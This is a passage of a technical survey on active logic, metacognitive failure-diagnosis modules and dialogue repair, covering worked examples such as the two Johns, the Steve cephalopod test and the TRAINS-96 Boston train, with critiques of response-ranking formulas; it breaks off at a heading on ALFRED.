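In an ordinary logic, the premise "it is 11:40" stays in place however long the proof takes. The reasoner could finish proving which route is better at 11:55 and still conclude that it has five minutes to spare. In active logic, a clock rule replaces Now(i) with Now(i + 1) at every step. When the clock reaches 11:45, the instruction to leave follows one step later, even if the reasoner is still comparing routes.

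Because the clock keeps moving, the reasoner must not inherit the time from one step to the next, or it would soon believe that it was both 11:44 and 11:45. The University of Maryland's introduction suggests thinking of a step as about a tenth of a second, which would allow about 3,000 steps in the five minutes before departure.

A deadline can also be a reason to leave a contradiction unresolved. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis imagine Dudley, who has to save Nell from an oncoming train. If he finds a contradiction in his beliefs, it may be best to set it aside, because the train could reach Nell while he traces the source.

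### Two people called John

Sometimes both halves of a contradiction are true, because they concern different people. In an example from *Presentations and This and That* (Miller and Perlis, 1993), Sally is talking about someone the listener takes to be his friend John. She says this person has a broken leg and a wife, but the listener's friend isn't married.

Miller and Perlis work through the confusion in nine steps. At step 1 the listener believes that John is unmarried, and at step 2 he hears about the leg and the wife. At step 3 he records the contradiction and drops both beliefs about John's marriage. At step 4 Sally tells him that he has the wrong person in mind.

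The listener now needs a way to refer to somebody whose name he doesn't know. At step 5 he reassigns the marriage and the broken leg to "the thing I at first took to be John", and at step 6 he restores the belief that his friend is unmarried. The main difficulty comes at step 7, when Sally says that the person she means is also called John. The listener notes at step 8 that the name is ambiguous, and at step 9 he replaces it with two new terms, which mean roughly "the person I called 'John' before step 2" and "the person I mistook for him". He can then assign every belief to the right person.

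This repair is more interesting than dropping a belief, because the reasoner changes its own vocabulary. But Sally makes the diagnosis. Miller and Perlis assume an adviser who points out the mistake, and say that fully explaining how a reasoner would come to suspect it without help is beyond the paper's scope. In terms of the later metacognitive loop, the listener notes the anomaly himself, gets much of the assessment from Sally and then carries out the repair.

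### A new definition of soundness

In classical logic, a rule is sound if its conclusion is true in every situation where its premises are true. Contradictory premises are never all true, so any rule that starts from them counts as sound, whatever its conclusion. A logic for reasoners with contradictory beliefs therefore needs a different standard. Anderson and colleagues supplied one in 2008 for a single reasoner in an unchanging world, using a simple language without "all" or "some".

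Anderson and colleagues start from the idea that inconsistent beliefs seem consistent until the reasoner notices the conflict. In their example, Fred believes that John is from the Midwest, that John is happy, and that if John is from the Midwest then he is unhappy, but Fred hasn't put these beliefs together. To represent Fred's view of the world, they treat "happy" as if it had different meanings in the second and third beliefs.

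The **apperception function** does this by attaching a number to each occurrence of a simple sentence. Occurrences with different numbers count as different sentences. Anderson and colleagues prove that there is always a numbering that makes the beliefs about the world consistent. Their proof gives every occurrence its own number, so no sentence appears twice and each can be true or false independently of the rest.

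A sentence about the world is then a "one-step active consequence" of a set of beliefs if it passes this test:

1. Choose a numbering that makes the beliefs consistent.
2. Remove any direct contradictions, ignoring the numbers.
3. Check whether the sentence follows classically from what is left.

The reasoner gets sentences about itself, such as the time or what it believed a moment ago, by looking at the clock and the list. A rule is active-sound if its conclusion is a one-step active consequence of its premises.

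Anderson and colleagues prove that the clock rule, the contradiction rule, modus ponens, inheritance and the two rules for looking up one's own beliefs are sound by this standard. They also prove that active consequence agrees with classical consequence when the beliefs about the world are consistent and have not been renumbered. The explosive rule, which allows any conclusion from inconsistent beliefs, is unsound.

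The beliefs P, P → Q and ¬Q show how the numbering blocks the explosion. One numbering gives Q, by treating the Q in ¬Q as a different sentence. Another gives Q → R for any R, because in classical logic a conditional is true when its first half is false. Q and Q → R together would prove R, but no single numbering gives both.

### A gap over two steps

The numbering has to carry over from one step to the next for this to work. In an earlier paper, *On the reasoning of real-world agents*, Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues reset all the numbers after each step. Johan Hovold showed in a 2005 master's thesis at Lund University that this made the logic explosive again. The reasoner can derive Q → R under one numbering, reset the numbers, and then use a different numbering to derive R.

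The 2008 version removes the automatic reset, but the repair looks incomplete. Its definition lets an apperception function give any number to any occurrence, including the number it had before. A reasoner could therefore undo the first numbering at the second step, and Hovold's derivation would still work. This casts doubt on the theorem that taking more steps adds no new conclusions about the world, but it doesn't affect the proof that the explosive rule is unsound, which concerns a single step. Requiring occurrences to stay separate once a numbering has separated them would probably fix this.

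A simpler way to let a program carry on safely after a contradiction is to give it very few rules. Anderson and colleagues describe a practical reasoner with only five: the clock, the contradiction rule, inheritance, modus ponens and a record of what it believes. Modus ponens can only extract the second half of a conditional that the reasoner already believes, so it can't produce a sentence about cheese unless cheese was already in the reasoner's beliefs. They accept that having so few rules limits what the reasoner can infer, and leave open which larger sets would be safe.

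### Which belief to keep

The proofs don't show which half of a contradiction is true. In the brother example, the timing happened to leave the reasoner with the right belief. If the reasoner drops B and ¬B but keeps the beliefs they follow from, modus ponens brings both back at the next step. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis say that the reasoner must then investigate what caused the conflict, but they leave that for future work.

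They also hoped for a stronger guarantee, that a reasoner receiving a finite number of inputs, however contradictory, would always become consistent again and stay so. They call a logic with this property "self-stabilizing". They proved that their main system stays consistent in the easy case, where its inputs are logical truths that don't mention the current time. They only conjectured that a powerful and natural class of self-stabilizing logics exists, and called this conjecture an "acid test" of their approach.

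Some contradictions go undetected. Suppose the five-rule reasoner believes four things about a shop: if the north road is open, the shop is open; if the north road is open, the shop is shut; if the north road is closed, the shop is open; and if the north road is closed, the shop is shut. These can't all be true, since the road is either open or closed. But the reasoner can't apply modus ponens until it learns whether the road is open, and until then it derives no direct contradiction to record. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis accept this behaviour as realistic for a reasoner with limited time. However, it means that an empty record of contradictions isn't evidence that the reasoner's beliefs are consistent.

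### Rivals that only contain the damage

Active logic belongs to a larger family called paraconsistent logics, which are simply logics that aren't explosive. Anderson and colleagues describe several ways to build one:

- **Weaker rules.** The designer removes or restricts the rules that let a contradiction spread.
- **Consistent subsets.** The reasoner accepts only what follows from every largest consistent subset of its beliefs.
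- **More truth values.** A well-known system has four: true, false, both and neither.
- **Extra operators.** A logic can say that A is possible and not-A is possible without implying that everything is.

If a reasoner believes A, ¬A and B, the largest consistent subsets of its beliefs are {A, B} and {¬A, B}. Under the second method, it keeps B and commits to neither A nor ¬A. That's sensible, but the method doesn't prompt it to find out whether A is true. Active logic adds the Contra sentence, which other rules can use to start an investigation or a repair. Anderson and colleagues make the same point about SNePS, another reasoning system that keeps track of the time, in which a contradiction implies nothing.

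Truth maintenance systems use a separate process to resolve contradictions. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis object that resolving a conflict about birds takes the same knowledge of birds as any other reasoning about them, so one process should do both.

The method of consistent subsets would handle the four beliefs about the shop correctly because, unlike active logic, it doesn't need a direct contradiction to appear first. But it has to test subsets for consistency, which takes the heavy computation that active logic was meant to avoid.

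### The ALMA reasoner

The program that runs active logic is called ALMA, short for "active logic machine". Purang (2001) presented a general-purpose version in *Alma/Carne* and reported success on many published examples of default reasoning. Perlis and Cox describe ALMA as a Prolog program, and the group also built a dialogue system on top of it. The version that Anderson and colleagues describe keeps searches short by moving beliefs past a certain age from active memory to a log file.

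A newer version, ALMA 2.0, is written in C, and its code is public on mclumd's *C-based Active Logic MAchine* page. It mainly adds a way to quote sentences precisely, so the reasoner can have beliefs about particular beliefs, including those of other agents.

Goldberg and Perlis tested it with an example about a cephalopod called Steve. The program starts with the beliefs that mollusks have shells, that cephalopods are mollusks and that cephalopods don't have shells. When it is given the fact that Steve is a cephalopod, it derives in one step that he has no shell. One step later, having derived that he is a mollusk, it derives that he has a shell.

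Goldberg and Perlis asked the program at successive steps whether it believed that Steve had a shell. At step 3 it answered no, because it distrusted both the belief that he had one and the belief that he didn't. By step 5 it had derived both beliefs again, and it answered both yes and no. It detected this second contradiction at step 6 and reinstated the belief that Steve has no shell at step 8. It also weakened its general rule to "mollusks *typically* have shells."

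This program goes further than the 1990 system by repairing the rule that caused the contradiction. It chooses the belief that comes from the narrower category, which is reasonable because narrow categories are often exceptions to broad ones. But Goldberg and Perlis wrote that preference into the program and told it to treat the report about Steve as certain. The preference would not help with the two Johns, where neither belief comes from a narrower category.

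A reasoner like ALMA, which draws every available conclusion at every step, soon has too many to process, even if all of them are correct. Brody, Austin and colleagues, in *Using Neural Networks to Control Glut in the Active Logic Machine*, trained a neural network to decide which inferences ALMA should make first. Brody and Perlis, in *Decision Transformers for Glut Control in the Active Logic Machine*, report that this worked and build on it with a newer type of network. Prioritizing inferences also affects self-monitoring, because ALMA records a contradiction only after deriving both halves. If the network gives one half a low priority, ALMA may not find the conflict until much later, or at all.

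## A general-purpose module for diagnosing and repairing failures

Active logic lets a reasoner notice conflicts among its stated beliefs, but many AI systems have no stated beliefs. A learning program may have only a table of numbers. The Maryland group had been writing a new loop for each such host. In *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems*, Schmill, Josyula and colleagues describe these early loops as rule-based and full of detailed knowledge about one host, with no sharp boundary between the monitor and the system it monitored. In 2007 the group set out plans for a single module that could attach to any host.

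The general-purpose module is meant to run the metacognitive loop in real time. This requires enough information about the host system's sensors, actions and results, and a way for the host to make the changes the module recommends.

Anderson, Schmill and colleagues, in *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition*, hoped to combine learning programs with commonsense reasoners because they thought neither was adequate alone. A learning program can improve with training, but it needs guidance about when, what and how to learn. A commonsense reasoner could provide that guidance, but it needs trainable parts to act on its conclusions.

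### Two kinds of generality

In 2008, Schmill and colleagues distinguished two ways a module can be general. A **system/domain-general** module works with a wide variety of host systems, as long as each exchanges data with it in a specified format, but it may be unable to handle some of a host's anomalies. An **anomaly-general** module has categories broad enough to cover virtually any specific anomaly, though connecting it to a new host may be tedious.

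A module could be easy to connect to a system but lack the categories it needs to diagnose failures there, or the reverse. For example, one module might connect to a dialogue system in an afternoon but have no category for a user who is joking, while another might have that category but take months to connect.

In 2010, Haidarian and colleagues claimed that connecting the module to a system was basically "plug-and-play" and that its categories were general enough for nearly every anomaly a system might face. They based both claims on what they called preliminary results from pilot studies. Engineers can check the first claim by attaching the module to various systems, but the second is much harder to check because it covers all the ways that systems fail.

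### What the host's designer must supply

The module knows nothing about a new host until the designer provides:

- **Expectations.** Cox, Oates and Perlis (2011), in *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*, give the example of an action "go to location X", with the expectation of being there within ten seconds.
- **Readings** from the host's sensors and internal states, to compare with the expectations.
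- **Corrections** that the host can carry out, such as retraining or making a new plan.
- The **cost** of each correction.
- **General facts about the host**, such as that it uses reinforcement learning. These tell the module which corrections could be relevant.

Haidarian and colleagues say that a designer can usually extract the expectations and corrections from an existing host without modifying it much. Schmill and colleagues were more cautious, saying that the approach requires a structured understanding of how the host's programs work. This seems more accurate. Sending sensor readings to another program is easy, but somebody has to work out what each action should achieve and assign costs to very different repairs. The module can learn some expectations later, which removes only part of this work.

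In *Metacognitive Guidance in a Dialog Agent*, McNany, Josyula and colleagues describe how a later version, GP-MCL, communicates with its host. The module runs as a server. The host registers its sensors and expectations, then sends regular updates over a network connection. When something goes wrong, the module replies with a suggestion, which the host can follow or ignore. The host then reports whether it followed the suggestion and whether that worked, so the module can learn which responses suit which failures.

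McNany and colleagues point out that a monitor built into a dialogue agent can easily access and change any of the agent's beliefs, but it competes with the agent's ordinary reasoning for computing resources. A monitor outside the agent takes extra work to connect but may be more flexible. The team planned to compare how the two arrangements handle errors in the agent's own assumptions and problems caused by the user.

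### Tracing a missing reward

The module has three ontologies, one for each stage of the loop. The **indications** ontology classifies signs of trouble, the **failures** ontology classifies possible causes, and the **responses** ontology classifies repairs. The lowest level of the indications ontology contains expectations, and the lowest level of the responses ontology contains the host's own corrections. The failures ontology is entirely abstract. A diagnosis therefore starts with a specific reading, moves up to general concepts, and comes back down to a correction the host can make.

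Schmill and colleagues illustrate this with a program that learns to collect rewards in an eight-by-eight grid. It uses Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that continually updates its estimate of the long-term reward of each action in each state. Suppose somebody has moved a reward from the square where it had always been, and the program is about to step left into that square. The program still expects its horizontal position to fall by one, its vertical position to stay the same and the reward to arrive.

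1. **Note.** The position readings are as expected, but no reward arrives. The module makes a fresh copy of the three ontologies for this anomaly. It enters the evidence that the failed expectation concerned a reward, and that a reading stayed unchanged when it should have changed. Together, these raise its belief in the general event "reward not received".
2. **Assess.** "Diagnostic links" lead from that event to two possible causes, "sensor failure" and "model error". Each has narrower versions. A sensor may report nothing or report faulty data, and the error may be in a predictive model or in a procedural one, which covers how the host does things. A Q-learner chooses actions by predicting their reward, so "predictive model failure" is a strong candidate.
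3. **Guide.** "Prescriptive links" lead from the suspected failure to "modify predictive models", and from there to three corrections available to this host. It can reset its Q values, which are its reward estimates, and learn them again. It can raise its exploration rate, ε, which is the probability that it takes a random action instead of the one it currently rates best. Or it can raise its learning rate, α, which controls how much each new experience changes an estimate.

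In 2007, Anderson and colleagues expected that resetting the Q values or raising the exploration rate ε would start the recovery, but that raising the learning rate α might not. A learner that rarely leaves its usual path may never find the reward's new square, however quickly it learns.

### Why the failures have their own layer

Earlier versions of the loop went straight from a failed expectation to a response. Schmill and colleagues added the middle layer because one symptom can suggest several failures, and some failures become plausible only when several symptoms occur together.

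The right response to a missing reward depends on why it is missing. If the reward has moved, resetting the Q values is reasonable. If the reward sensor has broken, a reset discards good estimates, and the program can't learn new ones because it can't detect rewards.

The layer also lets very different hosts share a diagnosis. In their 2007 paper on the ontologies, Schmill and colleagues trace two failures through it. A program playing a tank game loses its tank, which it expected to survive, and a dialogue system finds a contradiction in its record of what the user wants. Both count as an "unanticipated state change" and lead to "model error". Schmill and colleagues conclude that essential parts of coping with the unexpected are the same across domains.

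This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost anything that goes wrong in a computer is an unanticipated change of state, so two failures could easily fit the category. Anderson and colleagues also classified the destroyed tank differently in the same year, under "existence violation/death", with links to "model error" and to a failure concerning resources and cost. The difference did no harm here, since both classifications lead to "model error". But if the module's own designers could classify one event in two ways, an engineer connecting a new host might struggle to choose. Schmill and colleagues did say that the ontologies were still very much under development.

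### Beliefs as probabilities

The 2007 module used spreading activation, in which a failed expectation activates its node and the activation passes along the links. By 2008 the group had turned the ontologies into a Bayesian network, using the SMILE software package. A Bayesian network is a graph of linked variables. Each variable has a table of probabilities for its values, given each combination of values of the variables that feed into it.

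Cox and colleagues explain that every variable in the module is true or false. An indication is true if the module has observed it. A failure is true if it has happened, which the module has to infer because it can't observe failures directly. A response is true if it will probably repair the failure.

Here is a simplified version of that inference, with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the learner's model is out of date and a 2% chance that its reward sensor is broken, and that the two faults never occur together. An out-of-date model makes an expected reward go missing 50% of the time, and a broken sensor does so 90% of the time. When nothing is wrong, a reward goes missing 1% of the time.

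- Model out of date: 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.050
- Sensor broken: 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018
- Nothing wrong: 0.88 × 0.01 = 0.0088

The figures add up to 0.0768. Dividing each by this total gives the probabilities once a reward has gone missing, which are about 65% for a model fault, 23% for a sensor fault and 11% for no fault.

If another host has a cheaper sensor, with a 10% chance of being broken, the same calculation gives a 61% chance that the sensor is at fault and a 34% chance that the model is. The same symptom therefore leads to a different diagnosis.

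A strictly plug-and-play module would need link weights that suit every host, or a quick way to learn them. In 2007, Anderson and colleagues left open whether the weights would be similar across domains or each system would need its own. They also said that the links between the ontologies were very sparse, and that truly general reasoning would need many more. McNany and colleagues' later version starts with default weights and adjusts its probabilities using the host's feedback. This is a sensible compromise, but the module may give poor advice until it has had feedback on enough failures.

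### Choosing a response

In 2008, Schmill and colleagues ranked responses by what they called expected cost:

declared cost × (1 − belief that the response will work)

This score multiplies the cost of a response by the chance that it fails, which gives the expected amount wasted. The module tries responses in "reverse order" of this score, which presumably means lowest first. The example below uses invented numbers and includes resetting the reward sensor as a fourth option. The beliefs don't add up to 1 because more than one response might work.

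| Response | Cost | Belief at first | Score at first | Belief after raising ε fails | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise ε | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Raise α | 3 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 0.10 | 2.70 |
| Reset the sensor | 5 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Reset the Q values | 10 | 0.60 | 4.00 | 0.45 | 5.50 |

The module first raises ε, although it rates resetting the Q values as more likely to work, because a failed reset would waste more. If raising ε doesn't help, the module adds that result and any new failed expectations as evidence and recalculates the whole network, including the probabilities of the possible causes. In this example, a broken sensor now seems more likely, and resetting the sensor becomes the top-ranked repair.

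The rule's flaw is clearest when a response has a declared cost of zero. Because the rule multiplies by cost, that response always scores zero, the best possible score, even if the module assigns it no chance of working. If a designer gives "ignore the anomaly" zero cost, the module will rank it first, and lowering the belief that it works after it fails won't change its score.

The problem is milder for low-cost responses. Raising α has a cost of 3, so its score can never exceed 3.00. If the module has already tried it and reduced the belief to zero, it still ranks ahead of resetting the Q values, which scores 3.50 at a belief of 0.65. Schmill and colleagues write that the module moves on to the "next most highly rated" response, so the software may have skipped those that had failed, although the formula does not.

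Dividing the cost by the belief would work better. Suppose that responses A and B cost a and b, and succeed independently with probabilities p and q. Trying A first costs a + (1 − p)b on average, because the host tries B only if A fails. Trying B first costs b + (1 − q)a. Starting with A costs less when a/p is less than b/q, so the host should start with the response that has the lowest ratio of cost to belief. As the belief in a response with a nonzero cost approaches zero, its ratio grows without limit, and the response drops to the bottom of the list. The module can discard a free response that has no chance of working.

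The 2011 accounts describe the choice differently. Cox and Perlis, in *Self-adjusting autonomous systems*, write that the module finds the response with the highest expected utility, and Cox and colleagues say the same. Neither gives a formula, but the usual one would be:

belief × value of a repair − cost

If a repair is worth 20 in the example above, raising ε has an expected utility of 0.50 × 20 − 4 = 6, and resetting the Q values has 0.60 × 20 − 10 = 2. If a repair is worth 100, the expected utilities are 46 and 50, so the reset ranks first. This is an improvement, since an urgent failure can justify a high-cost response. A zero-cost response that can't work has a utility of zero, so any response with positive expected utility ranks above it. But the designer must now also specify the value of a repair.

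It isn't clear whether the software changed or only the description. The 2007 papers also mention expected utility, and the 2008 paper uses both terms.

### Engineering fault detection

Engineers already used fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR), which has stages similar to those of the metacognitive loop. A system detects a fault, isolates the component responsible and recovers, for instance by switching to a backup. Haidarian and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but argue that FDIR depends on a model of the particular system or on rules from experts, which limits where engineers can use it, and that its fixes tend to be specific. They say their approach avoids these problems because it gives a system the freedom to make discoveries.

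Those discoveries came largely from a search procedure, though. In the tank game, the program learned to deal with a new threat by testing actions whose effects it didn't know. The three ontologies help decide when to start such a search, but they don't carry it out. An engineer could add the same procedure to an FDIR system as one of its recovery methods.

General failure categories can be reused across systems, but they lose some precision. A diagnosis of "sensor malfunction" may be enough to trigger a recalibration on any robot, while an engineer with a detailed model of one robot's wiring might trace the same fault to a blown fuse. The detailed model is probably worth building for a satellite that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A general module makes more sense for cheaper systems that nobody would otherwise equip with a monitor.

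Schmill and colleagues considered the work of Stroulia, Ulam, Goel and others closer to their own. These researchers built systems that use models of their own reasoning to work out which component caused a failure, a task called credit assignment. Schmill and colleagues saw their module as a complement to this work and hoped to apply its lessons in a system that worked across domains.

### Meta-AQUA and richer explanations

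Meta-AQUA, a program by Michael Cox, goes much further in explaining its failures. It reads simple stories that another program generates and tries to explain why the characters act as they do. When an explanation fails, it examines a trace of the reasoning that led to it. It searches a library for a general pattern that matches the trace, and the pattern identifies what probably went wrong and what the program should learn. A planner then assembles a series of learning steps to change the program's background knowledge.

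Cox and colleagues give the example of someone who calls a new acquaintance Bill when his name is John. The symptom is a contradiction between the expected name and the real one. A system in the style of Meta-AQUA would explain the error as a mismatch between the cues present at the time and the way the person had stored the name in memory. It would then set the goal of storing the name so that it is easier to retrieve. The metacognitive loop might get no further than diagnosing a "model error" and recommending retraining.

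Cox and colleagues call the loop's Bayesian network "knowledge light" and Meta-AQUA's method "knowledge-rich". The network is easier to move between hosts, but Meta-AQUA's method provides more information about what to fix. However, someone has to write Meta-AQUA's library of patterns, and a pattern about memory retrieval is useless to a host without that kind of memory.

Meta-AQUA also recognises two kinds of problem that the loop's definition of an anomaly excludes. An impasse occurs when the program tries to form an expectation and can't. A surprise occurs when something happens and the program had neither formed nor tried to form an expectation about it. The loop detects neither, however broad its categories are, because no expectation has failed.

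Cox and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in both systems. The metacognitive loop had a weak model of perception and no model of memory, while Meta-AQUA had no model of action. Neither kept a record of personal experience, and neither had an explicit model of itself, so it couldn't identify which tasks it was good at. The researchers wanted an architecture designed for metacognition from the start, and outlined one called MIDCA.

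### Separate monitors in recent research

Researchers still disagree about whether monitoring belongs in a separate module. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) argue that it doesn't. The Common Model summarises what several theories of human-like minds have in common. In their proposal, thinking about one's own thinking uses the same memory and reasoning as thinking about anything else. They extend the model with a memory of past episodes, reports on the state of each component, and a way to imagine situations without confusing them with reality.

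One of their examples is a one-armed robot putting leftovers in a refrigerator. It opens the door, puts in one item, closes the door and immediately opens it again for the next. An instructor tells it to do better, so it recalls the whole episode, finds that it keeps returning to the same situation and learns to leave the door open.

A loop that expected every item to reach the refrigerator would have detected no problem. Even after the complaint, an external module would need the full record of the robot's actions to find the wasted ones, whereas the robot in the example already has that record. The example favours shared machinery, but it is an illustration, and Laird and colleagues report no experiment comparing the two designs.

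Builders of practical systems still use separate layers. *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* describes a two-level design for SAMI, a social agent that more than 11,000 people used over ten semesters in a Georgia Tech programme. One layer does the agent's ordinary work and a metacognitive layer handles revisions. Users often noted problems themselves and asked the agent to correct what it had recorded about them, either because its language model had made a mistake or because their circumstances had changed.

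Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, criticize existing systems for including metacognitive parts as "discrete modules" without coordinating them. Many reasoning methods for language models generate an answer and then check it. They cite research in which models that started with a poor approach seldom recovered and lost nearly 20% in performance. Oh and Gobet propose that a model should assess the difficulty of a task and choose a strategy before it starts. They haven't tested their framework.

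In *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, Shakarian (2026) surveys the field and finds the most progress in detecting errors. There is very little research on using detected errors to control how a system allocates its resources. Shakarian also warns that even very accurate error detection may not improve a system's results. For example, if a program sorts pictures into a hundred categories, learning that a label is wrong still leaves ninety-nine possibilities.

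A system can also perform well when its error detector is imprecise. Shakarian describes a system for mathematics problems in which fewer than half of the alarms were correct (a precision of 0.488), but overall accuracy was 0.877. After an alarm, the system passed the problem to a more powerful language model, so a false alarm probably used some extra computing time and did little other harm. Shakarian concludes that it may be best to judge a detector as part of a larger system. This also applies to the metacognitive loop, because its diagnoses are useful only if they lead to better repairs.

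In *Towards an Ontology for Robot Introspection and Metacognition*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues later proposed an ontology for tracing a system's metacognitive experiences, writing that nobody had yet developed one. The Maryland ontologies instead classify failures and repairs.

### How to test whether the module is general

In 2012, Perlis and Cox stated the group's main hypothesis, that the same core code would guide many applications, including some not yet designed. By then the team had attached a prototype to rovers, search-and-rescue robots, a simulated air traffic control system and a dialogue system. This is evidence that the interface works with different kinds of host, although the team did the connecting itself.

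The evidence for the categories is less independent. Perlis and Cox say that testing the hypothesis requires building ontologies for these domains and extracting what they have in common. For dialogue, the team built a complete set of ontologies from a review of research on conversation and from experiments in which people talked to chatbots. This is a good way to develop categories, but it can't test them, because the team fitted them to the domain.

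A test of domain generality would start by freezing the module's code, categories and default weights. Engineers from outside the group would then attach the module to hosts that were not used in its design, and record how long this took and whether they had to add anything to the core.

Testing whether the anomaly categories are general would require faults chosen by people who had never seen the ontologies. Two engineers could classify each fault separately, to show how often a category fits and how often they agree on it. A category as broad as "unanticipated state change" would probably fit many faults, so the test should also check whether the classification leads to a better repair.

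Evaluating the general-purpose module requires comparing it with alternatives. One could use the same expectations and corrections but skip the failure layer, and another could try the corrections in a fixed order. The hardest to outperform would be a monitor that a competent engineer wrote for the specific host system. The general module might perform worse than that monitor and still be worth having if it came close and saved most of the engineering work.

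The choice of host also matters. Schmill and colleagues admit that the learner in the grid has so few possible failures and responses that a programmer could easily anticipate them all and build the metacognition into the learner. They were building a simulated Mars rover with a planner, a language interface and a security system to give the module harder choices.

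## Demonstrations in human-computer dialogue

A program that talks to people can fail in far more ways than a learner in a grid world, but its users can tell it when it has failed. According to Haidarian and colleagues, dialogue was the main application of the metacognitive loop up to 2010. The evidence is mostly worked examples in which a program detects a misunderstanding and recovers from it.

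### Why conversation suits the loop

People often misunderstand each other and usually sort it out within seconds. In *Conversational repair and human understanding*, Hayashi, Raymond and Sidnell describe hitches, errors and misunderstandings as a routine part of everyday interaction. Dealing with them is called conversational repair.

In *Representations of Dialogue State for Domain and Task Independent Meta-Dialogue*, Traum, Andersen and colleagues take examples from recordings in which one person guides another along a route. Their maps of the same territory differ slightly, and neither person can see the other's. In one recording, the guide says to go left two inches. The follower does so and replies "right, okay", but the guide takes "right" as a direction and says "No, left." In another, the follower realises that the guide's instructions can't all be true of the train crossing on the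 follower's map, and stops to say where that crossing is. This is very close to the note stage of the loop, because the follower expects the instructions to fit together and notices that they don't.

Perlis, Purang and Andersen (1998), in *Conversational Adequacy*, argue that talking and reasoning about a conversation are "the very essence" of communication. Josyula, Fults and colleagues, in *Application of MCL in a dialog agent*, cite a 2005 finding by Anderson and Lee that more than half of dialogue management is talk about language. This figure covers only the work of managing a conversation, not everything people say.

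Dialogue is also a fairly easy test for the loop. A user who says "no" has detected the anomaly for the system, and "ask for help" is a practical response because someone is there to ask. A satellite with its antenna pointing the wrong way has to detect the problem itself and has nobody to ask.

### The Boston train

The group's best-known dialogue example uses TRAINS-96, a program from the University of Rochester that helps a person plan train routes. *The Design and Implementation of the TRAINS-96 System* (Ferguson, Allen and colleagues, 1996) describes a system that accepts speech, typing and graphical input and replies with speech and maps. In 1999, Traum and colleagues replaced its dialogue manager with their own program, which runs on active logic.

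Suppose a user says "Send the Boston train to New York." Two trains could fit that description: Northstar, which is at Boston, and Metroliner, which started at Boston but is now at Albany. The system sends Northstar. The user says "No, send the Boston train to New York."

A person would guess that the user means the other train. The original system treats the "no" and the command as unrelated instructions. It undoes the move, interprets the command from scratch and sends Northstar again. It does this each time the user repeats the command.

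Undoing the last action and obeying the new command is often the right policy. Traum and colleagues compare a set of nearly identical exchanges to show where it works and where it fails. Five of them are:

| First request | Train that moves | Correction | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send Northstar | Northstar | No, send Metroliner | The user misspoke or had a change of mind, or the system misheard |
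| Send Metroliner | Northstar | No, send Metroliner | The system misheard or made a mistake in execution |
| Send the Boston train | Northstar | No, send Metroliner | The system chose the wrong train |
| Send the Boston train | Northstar | No, send the Boston train | The system probably chose the wrong train, but the user hasn't named the right one |
| Send the Boston train | Metroliner | No, send Metroliner | The user may have misread the map |

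The original system handles the first three correctly. The fourth requires choosing a different train. The fifth is possible because the map identified trains by colour rather than name, so a user could watch the green train move and wrongly believe that Metroliner was the red one. Repeating the move would not help, and the user and the system need to discuss what has gone wrong.

### What the enhanced system records

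To tell these cases apart, a system must remember more than the user's words. Traum and colleagues' design keeps six records for each request:

- the **literal request**, which is the words themselves
- the **interpreted request**, which keeps any ambiguity, such as "a train associated with Boston"
- the **disambiguated request**, which names a particular train
- the **plan** for carrying it out
- the **action** the system takes
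- the **observation** of whether the action succeeded

The system can ask a different question depending on the problem. If it missed a word, it can ask what the word was. If it has the words but can't tell which train the user meant, it can ask which one.

Traum and colleagues trace the running program through a version of the example set in Toronto, where both Metroliner and Bullet are waiting.

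1. The user says "Send the Toronto train to Montreal." The program lists the trains at Toronto. It has no information about which one the user wants, so it takes the first on the list, Metroliner.
2. It records the belief that the user wants Metroliner to go to Montreal. It plans a route, moves the train and waits for a sign of approval.
3. The user says "No." The program takes this as a rejection of the previous request and records that the user does not want Metroliner to go to Montreal.
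4. Active logic's contradiction rule detects the conflict, and the program stops trusting either belief. A further rule then reinstates the more recent one.
5. The user repeats the command. The program finds the same two trains, but it now believes that the user doesn't want Metroliner, so it sends Bullet.
6. If the user rejects Bullet as well, no candidates remain, and the program asks the user to specify the train by name. A name overrides its earlier beliefs about what the user wanted.

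Haidarian and colleagues later described this as a full turn of the loop, in which the system notes that "Do X. No, do X" is contradictory and assesses that it may have picked the wrong train. But in the program, the contradiction appears as soon as the user says "No", before the command is repeated, and the program chooses Bullet simply because Metroliner has been ruled out. It never considers whether the error came from a wrong choice of train, a misheard word or a misread map. The example is therefore good evidence for the note and guide stages but shows hardly any assessment.

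The program also assumed that "no" always referred to the previous request or response, which Traum and colleagues planned to improve. They were also considering other ways to resolve contradictions. Trusting the newest information works when a user is making a correction, but in other situations a well-established belief might deserve more trust.

In another shortcut, which affects the Boston example itself, the program read "associated with" a city as "located at" that city. With Northstar at Boston and Metroliner at Albany, it would have found only Northstar and, after the rejection, would have had to ask for a name. A later example from McNany and colleagues seems to cover this missing case. Their system first interprets "the Chicago train" as Metroliner, which is currently in Chicago, and after a rejection chooses Northstar, which starts its journey there.

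### Guess first or ask first?

The 1999 program keeps guessing as long as it has a train left to try. Traum and colleagues say the choice between guessing and asking should depend on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how hard a mistake is to correct. They add that users have little tolerance for repeated confirmations when things are going well.

A simple calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let p be the probability that the guess is right, m the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of a question. If there are only two trains, a wrong guess reveals the right answer, so guessing first is better when

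(1 − p) · m < c

With two equally likely trains, p is one half, and the system should guess if a wrong move is less than twice as bad as asking a question. That is probably true of a simulated train, which the system can put back instantly, but much less likely to be true of a real train carrying passengers.

If there are n equally likely trains, a program that guesses by working down the list makes (n − 1)/2 wrong moves on average, so guessing gets worse as the number of trains grows. With five trains, it makes two wrong moves on average and four at worst, whereas a single question at the start would have identified the right train.

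Users may not wait that long. In a study of breakdowns in chatbot conversations, Li (2020) found that three failures in a row were a sign that the user was about to abandon the chatbot. With five equally likely trains, 40% of users would see at least three wrong trains in a row, because the right one would be fourth or fifth on the list.

### ALFRED's expectations

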